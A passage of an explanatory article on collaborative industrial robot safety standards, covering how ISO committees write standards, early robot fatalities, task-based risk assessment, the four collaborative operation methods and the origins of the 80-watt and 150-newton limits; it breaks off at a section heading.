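# Collaborative robot safety standards and their lessons for AI standards

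## What a safety standard is and how a committee writes one

Collaborative robot safety standards are technical documents that set the conditions under which people may work beside a moving industrial robot and, in some cases, come into contact with it. In the 1980s, a factory robot normally worked behind a fence and stopped when someone opened the gate. Today many lighter robot arms work on open benches next to people, and their designers plan for the arm to bump into somebody. Committees wrote the rules that made this acceptable, in a series of documents dating from 1999 to 2025. Following these standards is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

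### The robot and the robot application

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a Geneva-based federation of national standards bodies. Part 1 of the 2025 edition, ISO's *Robotics* standard for the robot itself, defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable arm that moves in three or more axes, together with its controller and the equipment for programming it. This is less than most people would picture, because it excludes the tool at the end of the arm (engineers say "end-effector"), such as a gripper or a welding gun. A robot without a tool can't do a job, and ISO treats it as an "incomplete machine".

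The integrator is the firm that buys the robot arm, fits the tool, writes the program, builds the installation and is responsible for the safety of the whole. The finished product is a robot application, which includes the robot, its tool, its workpieces, its task program and any supporting machinery. Older texts use "robot system" for roughly the same thing. ISO 10218 has two parts because two different firms need instructions. Part 1 covers hazards and misuse that the robot's manufacturer can reasonably foresee. Part 2 covers those that the integrator can reasonably foresee, according to the summary by the Estonian standards body EVS (2025).

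The distinction matters when one asks whether a given robot is safe to touch. In *Collaborative Robot Technical Specification ISO/TS 15066 Update*, a 2016 slide deck, Nelson Shea imagined a "wimpy" robot that juggles explosives or knives, a dangerous application even though the arm itself is harmless. For the same reason, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 avoids the term "collaborative robot", although vendors and users still say "cobot". It uses the term "collaborative application" for an application with at least one task during which a person and the robot application occupy the same safeguarded space.

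The standard also has a narrow scope. It applies to workplaces that are closed to the public and where the people near the robot are working adults. ISO excludes medical, military and consumer robots, among others. This makes the committee's work much easier, because it knows roughly who will be near the robot and why.

### What a standard commits its users to

BS 0, the British standard on standards, defines a standard as a text that its makers agreed on by consensus, that a recognised body approved, and that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use. Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, quote this definition and stress that another passage of BS 0 implies all standards are voluntary. A firm can ignore a standard, but if it claims to conform, it must meet every applicable requirement.

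The verb in a sentence shows whether it is a requirement. "Shall" introduces something the user must do to conform, "should" introduces a recommendation, "may" gives permission, and "can" only states that something is possible. A "shall" inside an explanatory note is a drafting error, as Nelson Shea told her audience. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, the German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, urged committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary and, if it is not, to consider leaving it out. Annexes are either normative (binding on anyone who claims conformity) or informative (optional), but a firm that chooses to use an informative annex has to use all of it as written.

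Machinery standards form a hierarchy, so a committee writing a robot standard builds on existing ones. The single type-A standard, ISO 12100, is at the top and gives general principles of risk assessment and risk reduction for every kind of machine. Type-B standards each cover one aspect of safety or one safety device across many machines. For example, ISO 13850 covers emergency stops, ISO 14120 covers guards, and ISO 13849-1 covers the safety-related parts of control systems. A type-C standard covers one kind of machine, and ISO 10218 is the type-C standard for industrial robots. Where a type-C standard differs from a type-A or type-B standard, the type-C standard takes precedence for machines built to it, so a specialist committee can depart from a general rule when it has good reason to.

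Control systems are an example of how the levels fit together. A safety-rated control function is one that somebody's safety depends on, such as halting the arm when a person opens a gate. Engineers therefore design it to keep working, or to fail safely, when a component breaks. Its performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest), grades how unlikely a dangerous failure is. Level d means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

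ISO 13849-1 defines that scale for machines in general, and the robot standard specifies which level each robot function needs. The 2011 edition of the robot standard required level d for almost every function. *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robot committee, explains that Part 2 now lists a default level for each function. The default for a protective stop, which a safeguard triggers automatically, is d. The default for an emergency stop is only c, which makes sense because it is a backup that works only when someone presses the button. A designer may depart from a default, but doing so requires a fuller risk assessment and more paperwork.

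### From proposal to published standard

ISO shares its rules of procedure with its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The current edition, the *Directives* of ISO/IEC (2026), took effect on 5 October 2026. Committees developed the robot standards under earlier editions, which had the same basic sequence of stages.

A project begins with a proposal, which may come from a national standards body, another committee or one of several other parties entitled to make one. The proposer has to justify the work, name a project leader and supply a first draft or an outline. The proposal then goes to the committee for that field, which for robots is ISO/TC 299. Each country chooses, for each committee, whether to be a participating member with a duty to vote, an observer, or neither. The participating members have twelve weeks to vote, or eight if the chair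 shortens the ballot. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four or five of the approving countries, depending on the committee's size, must also commit experts to the work.

The experts form a working group and write the text. Since October, every project has had to belong to a working group. Rossi (2026) justified this change in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* partly by the need for members to see who is doing what. Experts whom a country appoints act "in a personal capacity" and not as its official representatives. They therefore don't have to follow a national position, but an engineer from a robot manufacturer still works for that manufacturer.

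When the group agrees on a working draft, the committee circulates it to its members for comment, normally for eight weeks, and has to respond to every comment it receives. Several rounds may follow. The aim is consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders decide whether an objection is sustained and whether the interest behind it is important. They must try in good faith to resolve it, but they may record it and carry on, and the objector can then appeal. A determined minority can therefore delay a standard at this stage but can't veto it.

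All national bodies, including those with no part in the committee, then have twelve weeks to vote on the enquiry draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. The second condition can be harder to meet. If the only voters are twenty participating members, with fourteen for and six against, the draft meets the first condition with 70 per cent support but fails because 30 per cent of the votes are against.

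A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise the working group revises it, and a final draft usually goes out for a six-week vote with the same thresholds. Comments made at that stage come too late to change the text and are held for the next review.

This process takes years. The new rules automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, though this deadline can be extended once by up to twelve months. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, developed under the older rules, was due on 15 August 2022 and came out in February 2025, two and a half years late.

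A new standard carries a "stability date", at most five years after publication for a first edition, by which the committee must decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it. Each confirmation can extend that date by up to twelve years. This arrangement, which Rossi says starts in May 2027, replaces a similar system of periodic reviews. A committee can also reopen a standard early if it sees a reason to.

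### Technical specifications

ISO can publish a technical specification (TS) on a subject that is still developing, through a shorter process than a standard requires. A TS may contain "shall" requirements, as a standard does, but it does not need a vote among all national bodies. It needs only a two-thirds majority of the committee's participating members in an eight-week ballot. A draft that fails to win approval as a standard can also be published as a TS if it passes that ballot. Two technical specifications may offer competing solutions to the same problem, as long as neither conflicts with an existing international standard.

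The most important example here is ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), ISO's specification for collaborative applications. Nelson Shea described it at the time as "not quite ready to be a standard", and expected that experience with it and further research would feed into the next edition of the full standard, ISO 10218. The committee confirmed the specification unchanged in 2022, then moved most of its requirements into Part 2 of that edition in 2025.

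### How a voluntary text gains legal force

The European Union's Machinery Directive obliges manufacturers to meet essential health and safety requirements. The European Commission then asks the European standards bodies, CEN and Cenelec, to write standards that fill in the technical detail. CEN can adopt an ISO text under a cooperation pact called the Vienna Agreement, as it did with ISO 10218, approving Part 1 as EN ISO 10218-1, *Robotics* (2025). The Commission checks the result against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes the text a harmonised standard with full legal effect. Both parts of the robot standard reached this step on 7 September 2026, with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026).

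A manufacturer that builds a machine to the harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The AI Act uses the same device for high-risk AI systems. In its guidance on the Act, the European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because the authority has to show that the product does not conform. A manufacturer may ignore the standard and satisfy the law in some other way, but then it has to show that its product conforms. Most of the requirements that ISO first published in a technical specification in 2016 gained this standing in Europe only ten years later, as part of a full standard.

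IBF Solutions reports that publication in the Official Journal had been in doubt because of a copyright dispute. ISO sells its standards (the 33 pages of ISO/TS 15066 cost 179 Swiss francs), but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them. The citation under the Machinery Directive will be short-lived because a new Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. Article 20 of the regulation keeps the presumption of conformity, as the European Commission notes in a draft request to the standards bodies.

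Outside this system, a country usually adopts a standard as its own national standard. Any ISO member may republish an ISO standard this way, and CEN's members must adopt European standards without changes. The 2012 edition of the US national robot standard, ANSI/RIA R15.06, consists of the two parts of ISO 10218 from 2011. ANSI is the American National Standards Institute, and RIA was the robot industry's trade association.

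Adoption alone does not make R15.06 law, and the United States has no counterpart to the EU's presumption of conformity for machinery. Pressure to follow the standard comes mainly from workplace safety law. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, the agency that enforces the Act, has policed robots largely through that duty and through general rules on machine guarding. After an accident, an inspector can use R15.06 as evidence that the industry knew about the hazard and how to address it.

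## Fences and task-based risk assessment, 1961 to 1999

General Motors put the first industrial robot to work in 1961, seven years after George Devol invented it (Ostermann, Huelke and Kahl, 2013). The early machines were hydraulic, meaning that oil under high pressure moved the arm. *Safety of Industrial Robots* (Fryman and Matthias, 2012) describes them as large and powerful, with simple controls that nobody could fully trust. Because the arm could kill someone and might not stop on command, engineers put a fence around it. A fence protects people even when the controls fail, as long as everyone stays outside it.

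That condition does not always hold, because somebody has to enter the cage when a robot jams, drops a part or needs a new program. Fryman, who directed standards work at the Robotic Industries Association (RIA), and Matthias, a researcher at the robot manufacturer ABB, call the cage a success "at least for normal operations that did not require human intervention".

### The first deaths

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant, is usually named as the first person killed by a robot. In January 1979 he climbed into a storage rack where a one-ton robot fetched parts. According to Schneier and Ottenheimer's *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023), other workers had decided that the robot was running too slowly, and it was still moving when it struck his head. The Michigan appeals judge Sullivan wrote that Williams had gone to the third level of the rack to investigate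 a malfunction, and dated the death to 26 January, a day later than most accounts. A jury ordered the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay the family $10 million, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. The family had argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. Two years after Williams's death, Kenji Urada died at Kawasaki Heavy Industries in Japan, also after going to a malfunctioning robot.

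The best-documented early case is a death at an American die-casting company in July 1984. Investigators from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, visited the plant a month later. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) call it the first publicly documented robot death in the United States in *Robot-Related Fatality Involving a U.S. Manufacturing Plant Employee*. They may not have known about Williams, or may not have counted the machine in that case, which fetched parts from a rack, as a robot.

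The robot took hot castings out of a die-casting machine, dipped them in a tank and fed them to a press, in a cycle of 27 steps that lasted about a minute. Safety rails with an interlocked gate (one that stops the robot when it opens) guarded the cell, but NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* records a 32-inch (81 cm) gap beside the gate and a 19-inch (48 cm) gap at the far end. The operator, a 34-year-old man with 15 years' experience in die casting, went in with an air hose, probably to clear scrap metal off the floor. The back end of the robot swung round and pinned him against a steel post.

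The company had installed that post to block the arm if it moved erratically. The robot stalled against the man's chest and kept pushing. A colleague at the next machine heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. Workers tried and failed to back the robot off with its teach pendant, the hand-held control box used for programming. The director of manufacturing freed the man with a pendant from another robot, but the man died five days later.

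NIOSH concluded that the main factor "may have been" the operator's behaviour. Three weeks earlier he had finished a one-week course that warned against entering the cell while the robot was running, and colleagues had warned him too. His behaviour is hard to accept as the main explanation, because he could have walked in through a gap nearly as wide as a doorway, and the pole that trapped him was there by design. The company responded by putting up a fence that covered the gaps. *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots*, an alert NIOSH issued in December 1984, added that he had apparently presumed the space behind the arm to be safe. Its recommendations put the design of the installation first, ahead of training and supervision.

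Sanderson and colleagues compared the case with four deaths in Japan. One repairman had climbed over a safety fence while the robot was running, and it pushed him into a grinding machine. Another worker died because a colleague started a welding robot without knowing that he was still within its reach. All five victims were experienced, went in to fix something themselves, and bypassed a safeguard on purpose or by accident. The robot then struck them from behind and crushed them against other equipment. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that five cases are few, but the pattern suggests that training alone would not have prevented such deaths, since the victims were trained and were trying to keep production going.

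Sanderson and colleagues cite a Swedish series of 36 robot accidents from the period, of which 14 happened in normal operation and 15 during repair, programming or setting up. A robot normally spends far more hours in production than under repair, so similar counts imply a much higher risk per hour for the people doing the repairs. Entry for maintenance and inspection was still the most common cause of the Japanese accidents that Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) analysed.

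### What the standards of 1986 and 1992 required

The RIA was already drafting an American standard when the die-cast operator died. In its 1984 proposal, it said that the means and degree of safeguarding should match the type and level of hazard. Chains, ropes, railings and lines on the floor only warn people, so a more dangerous robot might need a six-foot chain-link fence with an interlocked gate. The standard did not include a detailed method for matching safeguards to risk until fifteen years later.

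ANSI published the finished document, the 15-page *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems*, on 13 June 1986 as the first edition of R15.06. It covered the construction, installation, safeguarding, testing and start-up of robots and the training of people who worked with them. The following year the workplace safety agency OSHA told its staff they could use the standard when evaluating robots.

In its *Guidelines for Robotics Safety* (1987), OSHA preferred either an interlocked fence that nobody could get through, over, under or around with the gate closed, or a fixed fence that could be removed only with tools. It accepted a low railing or a hanging chain, which it called an awareness barrier, only where the hazard was minimal and a real fence was not feasible. The rails at the die-casting company would not have met these conditions. OSHA also accepted pressure-sensitive mats and light curtains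 (rows of light beams that detect a person crossing them). It advised against ultrasonic, radio and camera detectors unless a specific analysis justified them, because laboratories were still testing their reliability.

In 1992 the RIA issued a second edition of R15.06, and ISO published the first ISO 10218, which Europe adopted as EN 775. By then robots were much more widely used, especially in welding, because of electric models with servo control, which constantly measures and corrects the arm's position. The two documents had a similar scope, but according to Fryman and Matthias, the American text had more detail for the people who integrated and used robots, while the ISO text put more weight on the manufacturer's duties. This split matches the law, which mainly binds the manufacturer in Europe and the employer in the United States.

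Both texts still relied on keeping robots out of people's reach, but they paid more attention to the choice of safeguards and to workers who had to go inside the fence for maintenance and setting. Opening an interlocked gate stops automatic operation, which is what a cleaner needs, but a programmer has to stand close to the arm and watch it move. Nelson Shea later pointed out that a "one size fits all" rule can leave workers unable to do certain tasks without defeating the safeguards.

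### The teaching speed and the enabling switch

Programmers taught most robots of the time by a method called teach-and-repeat. The programmer moved the arm step by step with the pendant, and the controller stored each position and later replayed the sequence. During programming, the standards relied on two protections that did not need a fence.

The 1986 edition of R15.06 recommended that a robot arm under pendant control move no faster than 250 millimetres (about 10 inches) per second while the programmer was within its reach. In its 1984 alert, NIOSH had asked only for "reduced speeds consistent with adequate worker response", without giving a number. OSHA repeated the figure of 250 millimetres per second in 1987 but cited no experiment or calculation for it. OSHA's current technical manual, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, explains that this speed is slow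 enough for a person to avoid hazardous contact and that it also reduces the likely injury.

Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a programmer needs half a second to notice an unexpected movement and start to step back. In that time the arm covers 12.5 centimetres at 250 millimetres per second, but a metre at two metres per second. The limit looks like a sensible judgement about human reactions, expressed as a round number. It doesn't measure how hard a blow the body can take, and it protects only people with room to get away, because a strong arm can crush a person against a post even when it moves slowly.

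The other protection was the enabling switch, a control on the pendant that the programmer has to hold for the robot to move. The usual modern version has three positions, and the robot moves only while the switch is in the middle one. It is designed to stop the arm if the programmer lets go or squeezes hard, because a startled person may do either.

A welding program that works at slow speed may fail at full speed, so programmers sometimes need to watch the robot run at production speed from inside the fence. The 1999 edition of R15.06 separated this step, called attended program verification, from teaching. For verification at high speed, it required an enabling device, enough clearance for the programmer to stay out of the robot's way, and more reliable stopping circuits.

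### The 1999 edition

The third edition of R15.06, approved on 21 June 1999, ran to 75 pages, five times the length of the first. More than 50 people helped draft it over four years, according to the trade magazine American Machinist. The most important addition was a structured risk assessment. Fryman and Matthias explain that every robot installation differs in its purpose, location and operation, so a general list of safeguards cannot fit them all. They also stress that an assessor must consider each task together with its hazard. The same moving arm poses a different risk to an operator loading parts from outside the fence than to a mechanic changing the gripper.

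In 1995, representatives of labour, industry and government formed a group under ANSI's machine-tool safety committee. The group aimed to bring American practice at least up to the level of EN 1050, the European standard on risk assessment for machinery (Etherton et al., 2001). The robot committee was working on its own text in the same years.

The committee had received comments on the 1992 edition that some firms did not want to carry out risk assessments, so it offered them a prescribed method as an alternative. Clause 8 of the standard set out this method as a fixed sequence of safeguarding steps, while Clause 9 set out the risk assessment, with a suggested scoring method in an annex. Firms that used the prescribed method could skip the assessment but always had to install "control reliable" stopping circuits, designed so that a single fault can't prevent a stop. Firms that did the assessment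 needed these circuits only if the assessed risk called for them.

The edition also tightened the rules for safeguarding devices. A safety mat, for example, had to detect a 30 kg weight on a disc 80 mm wide anywhere on its surface and respond in less than a tenth of a second. New installations needed two separate stopping circuits, one for the emergency stop and one for signals from safeguards or operators.

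According to *Reflecting on Robot Safety* (Fryman, 2002), the most contentious issue was what to do about robots already in use. Everyone agreed that new installations should meet the new rules. Some committee members did not want to revisit old installations, but others objected that those which had broken the previous standard did not deserve another "free ride".

The compromise treated the robot differently from the cell around it. An existing robot had to meet only the requirements in force when it was made, because changing its hardware could be difficult or impossible. Manufacturers got 24 months to redesign their products and sell off old stock. Cells were easier to change, and firms could spread the cost because they normally rebuilt them every five to seven years. At a minimum, even an old cell now had to stop its automatic cycle if anyone entered the robot's restricted space, and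 it needed an emergency stop that met the electrical code.

An old robot in a new cell was the hardest case, because the cell had to satisfy the 1999 rules even though the robot did not. Most older robots had a single stopping circuit. An integrator could add a second one outside the robot, though Fryman conceded that this "may be much easier said than done". The last deadline passed in June 2002. Three years later, Fryman counted over 12,000 copies of the standard in distribution (*ANSI/RIA Remains Widely Accepted Standard for Safety*, 2005). That count indicates interest in the standard but doesn't measure how many cells complied.

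### A worked example

The procedure has changed little in outline since 1999. OSHA's current manual describes it for the 2012 edition of R15.06. The integrator is responsible for the assessment and should involve the employer and the workers concerned. The team lists every task, including cleaning and repair, and the hazards of each. It then estimates the risk of each combination of task and hazard, chooses measures to reduce it, and checks that they work once in place. Two identical robots in the same factory need separate assessments, because one may stand next to a wall and the other beside a walkway.

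To estimate the risk, a team can use the scoring matrix in RIA TR R15.306, a technical report that the RIA published well after the 1999 standard. The version here is the one that Nelson Shea reproduced in 2016. It asks for three ratings:

- Severity of the injury: minor, moderate or serious.
- Exposure to the hazard: low or high.
- Avoidance, meaning the chance that the person can escape harm: likely, not likely or not possible.

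The die-casting cell of 1984 is a good test of task-based risk assessment. The task is clearing scrap from the floor while the robot runs, and the hazard is that the back end of the robot can trap a person against the pole. The injury can be fatal, so severity is "serious". Colleagues had seen the operator inside the running cell before, and scrap builds up on every shift, so a team would probably rate exposure as "high". The robot's back end comes from behind and the pole blocks the way out, so avoidance is "not possible". Together, these ratings give a risk level of "very high", the highest of five.

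The risk level determines which kinds of measure the team may rely on. Machinery standards rank measures in three steps. Inherently safe design comes first, which means removing the hazard, replacing it with something less dangerous, or changing the process so that people have less reason to go near it. Safeguards such as fences, interlocks and light curtains come second. Information for use comes last, and includes warning signs, training, working procedures and protective clothing. For a very high risk, the main protection has to come from design or safeguards, and training and signs may only supplement them.

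In this case, design measures would include removing the pole and letting the scrap fall into a bin that workers can empty from outside. Sanderson and colleagues recommended against such poles. They also mentioned an American manufacturer whose robots reversed when they met an unexpected obstruction, which could have released the operator. The main safeguard would be a fence without gaps and with an interlocked gate that stopped the robot before anyone came in to clean. The company had relied heavily on a training course and spoken warnings, which would not have been acceptable under the matrix as the main protection against this hazard.

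The team then scores the task again with the fence in place. Severity is still serious, because the robot is as strong as before, but exposure falls from high to low, since people no longer routinely work beside the moving machine. This takes the risk out of the top level. If the risk is still too high, the team adds another measure and rescores the task.

The matrix can also justify having no fence. A minor injury rates no higher than "low" even when exposure is high and the injury can't be avoided. If a robot could never do more than minor harm, an assessor could in principle let people work next to it all day. The fence, which had been the starting point in the 1960s, had become one possible result of the assessment.

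The order of measures also makes the manufacturer and the integrator responsible for most design decisions and safeguards, and the employer responsible for the remaining measures. This makes sense because the manufacturer and integrator can remove a hazard once, while an employer who depends on training has to get every worker to behave correctly on every shift.

### Do different assessments agree?

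A method for deciding whether a robot needs a fence should produce similar results whoever uses it, but assessors could disagree about the scores in the example. An assessor who thought an alert operator might hear the robot coming would rate avoidance as "not likely" instead of "not possible", and the risk would drop below the top level.

Much of the research on this problem comes from Québec. Hazardous industrial machines caused 64,000 accidents and 100 deaths there between 1999 and 2003, according to *Machine Safety* from IRSST, the province's research institute for occupational health and safety. IRSST researchers found 108 tools for estimating machine risk, most of them matrices of the kind described above.

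Gauthier, Lambert and Chinniah (2012), in *Experimental Analysis of 31 Risk Estimation Tools Applied to Safety of Machinery*, chose 31 risk estimation tools and applied each to the same 20 hazardous situations. They took the situations from real workplaces and described each with a picture and enough detail to select a rating. Two teams of researchers scored everything independently and then settled their few differences. Because the tools had between two and fifteen risk levels, the researchers converted the results to a percentage scale on which each tool's highest level equalled 100.

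The results varied widely, with averages over the 20 situations ranging from 37.5 per cent for the most lenient tool to 91.7 per cent for the strictest. In one situation where the possible harm was not life-threatening, 11 tools gave their lowest risk level and four gave their highest. In another, where death or amputation was possible, 16 tools gave their highest level and one gave its lowest. The tools agreed well only on the most obviously dangerous situation, which 25 of the 31 rated at their highest level.

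Part of this spread comes from the percentage scale. A tool with only two levels can't score below 50 per cent, so tools with few levels look strict. The scale doesn't explain all of the spread, because averages ranged from 37.5 to 86.3 per cent even among tools with exactly four levels. The cases in which one tool gave its minimum and another its maximum would also remain under any reasonable conversion.

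More complicated tools did no better. Those that combined severity with a single rating for probability averaged 68.8 per cent, and those that split probability into three ratings averaged 68.3. The choice of categories mattered more. One tool had only two grades of severity, for reversible and irreversible harm, so the loss of a fingertip received the same grade as a death.

Gauthier and colleagues also criticised two tools that used only severity, exposure and avoidance. These tools don't rate the probability of the dangerous event itself, so their scores don't fall when a reliable control system makes that event rare. Both tended to give high scores. The RIA matrix wasn't tested, but it uses the same three inputs and may well have the same weakness. If a tool rates nearly everything as high, a firm can't use it to decide which hazard to deal with first, and an integrator could end up fencing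 off a robot that doesn't need a fence.

Ordinary assessors would probably agree less closely than the two research teams in this comparison of tools, since both teams were experts working from the same tidy descriptions. In earlier IRSST training, which reached more than 560 people in 16 sessions, groups that assessed the same tasks on the same machine came to different results. A later experiment by Gauthier, Chinniah and colleagues (2018), in *Risk assessment in safety of machinery*, found that the probability of harm caused particular difficulty. An engineer can often work out how badly a given arm could injure someone, but it is much harder to know, before the robot has started work, how often a person will step into its path and whether that person will get out of the way in time.

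## The first rules for robots without fences, 2000 to 2011

From 1999 a risk assessment could in principle show that a robot needed no fence, but the standards contained almost no guidance on how a person could work next to a running robot during production. Some firms wanted people and robots to work this way, because fences cost money and take up floor space. Factories were also making smaller batches of more varied products, so it often paid to automate part of a job and leave the rest to a person. Fryman and Matthias report that interested firms held back because no standard supported them.

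### What made shared space possible

Early safety systems relied on hardware rather than software, with hard-wired switches that cut the power and metal stops that limited how far the arm could swing. In the 2000s, better microprocessors and certifiable electronic parts allowed manufacturers to sell controllers with safety-rated software. This software constantly checks the arm's position and speed, and stops the arm if either goes outside a set range. An integrator could then keep an arm away from a workbench by entering a boundary in the controller instead of bolting on a metal stop.

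The robot application must also detect people. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across the area around the robot and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. The robot can slow down when somebody enters an outer zone and stop when they enter an inner one. As late as 2012, according to Fryman and Matthias, safety-rated sensors could only detect whether something was in a predefined zone. This was enough to stop a robot, but continuously adjusting its speed to a person requires measuring where that person is and where they are heading.

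Lightweight arms made collisions less harmful, because a lighter arm carries less energy at the same speed. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed one, and the robot manufacturer KUKA turned it into a product called the Lightweight Robot (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, *Requirements for Safe Robots*). The Danish firm Universal Robots began selling small arms for use beside people in 2008.

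### Two origins of the idea

The word "cobot" originally meant a machine with no motors to move its load. In 1995 J. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin, mechanical engineers at Northwestern University, received a grant from the General Motors Foundation. They watched workers at a truck plant in Fort Wayne, Indiana, guide dashboards and heating units into cabs on a moving line. The parts were awkward and sometimes had to go in at odd angles, so the workers tired quickly and had back pain. The plant's robots were behind fences and could not help, according to Northwestern Engineering's *20 Years Later* (2016).

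In Colgate and Peshkin's design, the worker pushed the load and a computer steered it. A wheel rolls easily forwards but resists a sideways push, so a computer that turns the wheel can set the load's path without supplying any of the force. Colgate told IndustryWeek in *Here Come Cobots* (2004) that the idea for the steered wheel came to him during a church service. He and Peshkin considered adding powerful motors but "decided it was too dangerous", and later versions had motors that supplied only limited force.

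They first called the invention a "programmable constraint machine" and offered $50 to anyone in the laboratory who came up with a friendlier name. Brent Gillespie, a postdoctoral researcher, won with "cobot". In 1996 Colgate, Peshkin and Witaya Wannasuphoprasit defined a cobot as a robotic device that "manipulates objects in collaboration with a human operator", a definition quoted in *Cobot*.

The RIA, by contrast, coined the term "collaborative robot" in 2003 with "'big, bad' six axis articulated robots" in mind, the kind that factories already had, as Jeff Fryman told Simard (2016) in *ISO TS/15066's Family Tree*. It did not foresee small robot arms working among people on an assembly line. A big robot can always injure someone, so protecting people means stopping it, slowing it down or putting it under a person's direct control. This helps explain why most of the methods the standard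 later recognised work with a conventional robot.

### The four methods

The 2006 and 2011 editions of ISO 10218 described four ways to protect a person who shares a space with a robot, and an application can combine them.

With a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space. Its motors can stay powered, so it can resume work quickly once the person has left. The controller checks that the arm is still and cuts the power if it detects a fault. This lets a worker, for example, load a part into a large robot's gripper.

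In hand guiding, the worker leads the robot with controls mounted near the tool, including an enabling switch and an emergency stop. The robot provides the strength and moves only as the worker directs. In its manual, Universal Robots distinguishes this from "free drive", in which a programmer pushes the arm by hand to teach it positions. Under the standard, free drive is only a way of programming, although many people would call it collaborative.

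Speed and separation monitoring lets the robot keep working while a person is nearby, as long as it can stop before the two touch. The required distance depends on how fast each is moving and how long the robot takes to react and brake. If the person comes too close, the robot slows down, moves away or stops.

Power and force limiting is the only one of the four methods that allows a moving robot to touch someone. Designers can reduce the arm's moving mass, round or pad its surfaces, and have the controller limit its force. Fryman and Matthias thought this might be the most challenging method, because contact was "no longer a taboo" and engineers had to understand and control it. According to EWI's *Understanding Collaborative Robot Safety* (2018), this method also needs a purpose-designed robot, whereas a standard robot with added safety devices can use the other three.

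A robot that can't do serious harm can have somewhat less reliable controls. Matthias (2013) illustrated this in *Status of Standardization*, a presentation to ABB's customers, with the usual ratings for severity, exposure and avoidance. A conventional robot can cause permanent injury, so its safety functions need performance level d even if people are rarely within reach. If a robot can cause only injuries that heal, level c is enough even when someone works beside it all day.

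### ISO 10218-1:2006

In 2001, the American robot safety committee began revising the international standard, using its own 1999 edition of R15.06 as the basis. *Robot Safety Standard to be Revised* (Fryman, 2010) reports that by August 2010 the ISO working group had met 25 times and included representatives of ten countries. Nelson Shea, who led the group, later recalled that its members had asked why a robot needed guards if the application could not hurt anyone.

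The group first produced ISO's *Robots for industrial environments* (2006), the new Part 1 of ISO 10218. Part 2 took another five years. The United States adopted Part 1 in 2007 but also kept the 1999 edition of R15.06, so the RIA published a technical report to explain how the new robot features fitted with the old rules.

The 2006 edition set numerical limits for every method except the monitored stop. In hand guiding and speed and separation monitoring, the robot could move no faster than 250 millimetres per second, even if a risk assessment would have allowed more. The committee probably took this limit from the American rule for programmers standing next to the arm. The limit makes little sense for separation monitoring, where a person several metres away is in no danger from a faster robot.

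For power and force limiting, the edition capped dynamic power at 80 watts and static force at 150 newtons, roughly the weight of a 15-kilogram object. Static force matters when the robot presses someone against a surface. Power also accounts for movement, since it equals force multiplied by speed. A robot pushing with 150 newtons reaches 80 watts at about 530 millimetres per second.

Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, read the speed, power and force limits as alternatives, so a robot had to meet only one. On this reading, the limits were loose in some situations. A robot that met only the power limit could push with 320 newtons at 250 millimetres per second, more than twice the force limit. A robot that met only the speed limit could push as hard as its motors allowed, and the die-casting accident of 1984 had shown how dangerous a strong arm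 is to a trapped person.

### Where 80 watts and 150 newtons came from

No available source shows where the committee got these two numbers. Both had appeared in earlier safety rules for other purposes, so the committee may have borrowed one or both.

Japan had used an 80-watt threshold since 1983. After Kenji Urada's death, its labour ministry required a fence or similar protection wherever contact with a running robot could endanger a worker, but exempted machines whose drive motors were rated at 80 watts or less. Fujimori (藤森), in *産業用ロボットの特別規制について* ("On the special regulation of industrial robots"), explains that officials considered such machines unlikely to endanger anyone. They exempted some other machines on the same grounds, such as those that only repeat one simple movement. Slides from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare list ISO's former limits beside the Japanese threshold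 but do not say that one came from the other.

The two rules also used different measures. The Japanese threshold applies to the motor's power rating, which does not determine how hard the arm can push. With suitable gearing, an 80-watt motor that moves an arm at 100 millimetres per second could in theory push with 800 newtons. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2014) measured the force that motors of about this size exert on an operator, three decades after the ministry set the threshold.

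The figure of 150 newtons appears in ISO 14120, the general standard for machine guards. For guards that close under power and have a protective function, the 2002 edition limited the force to 150 newtons and the kinetic energy to 10 joules. Ikeda and Saito (2005), in *Proposal of Inherently Safe Design Method and Safe Design Indexes*, considered using these values for robots a year before the ISO robot standard came out. They objected that nobody had specified which part of the body could take such a force, or under what conditions, so there was little basis for applying it to robots. In their own tests, the upper arm tolerated less than half that force from a small probe.

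Japan kept its threshold longer than ISO did. In July 2013, Kawasaki Robotics told customers in its *e-News No. 25* (2013) that Japanese law still required a fence around any robot above 80 watts, although ISO allowed people and robots to work together. The ministry changed its rules that December to permit collaborative operation, as Saito, Hoshi and colleagues (2015) report in *Global harmonization of safety regulations for the use of industrial robots*.

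### Tests that undermined the fixed limits

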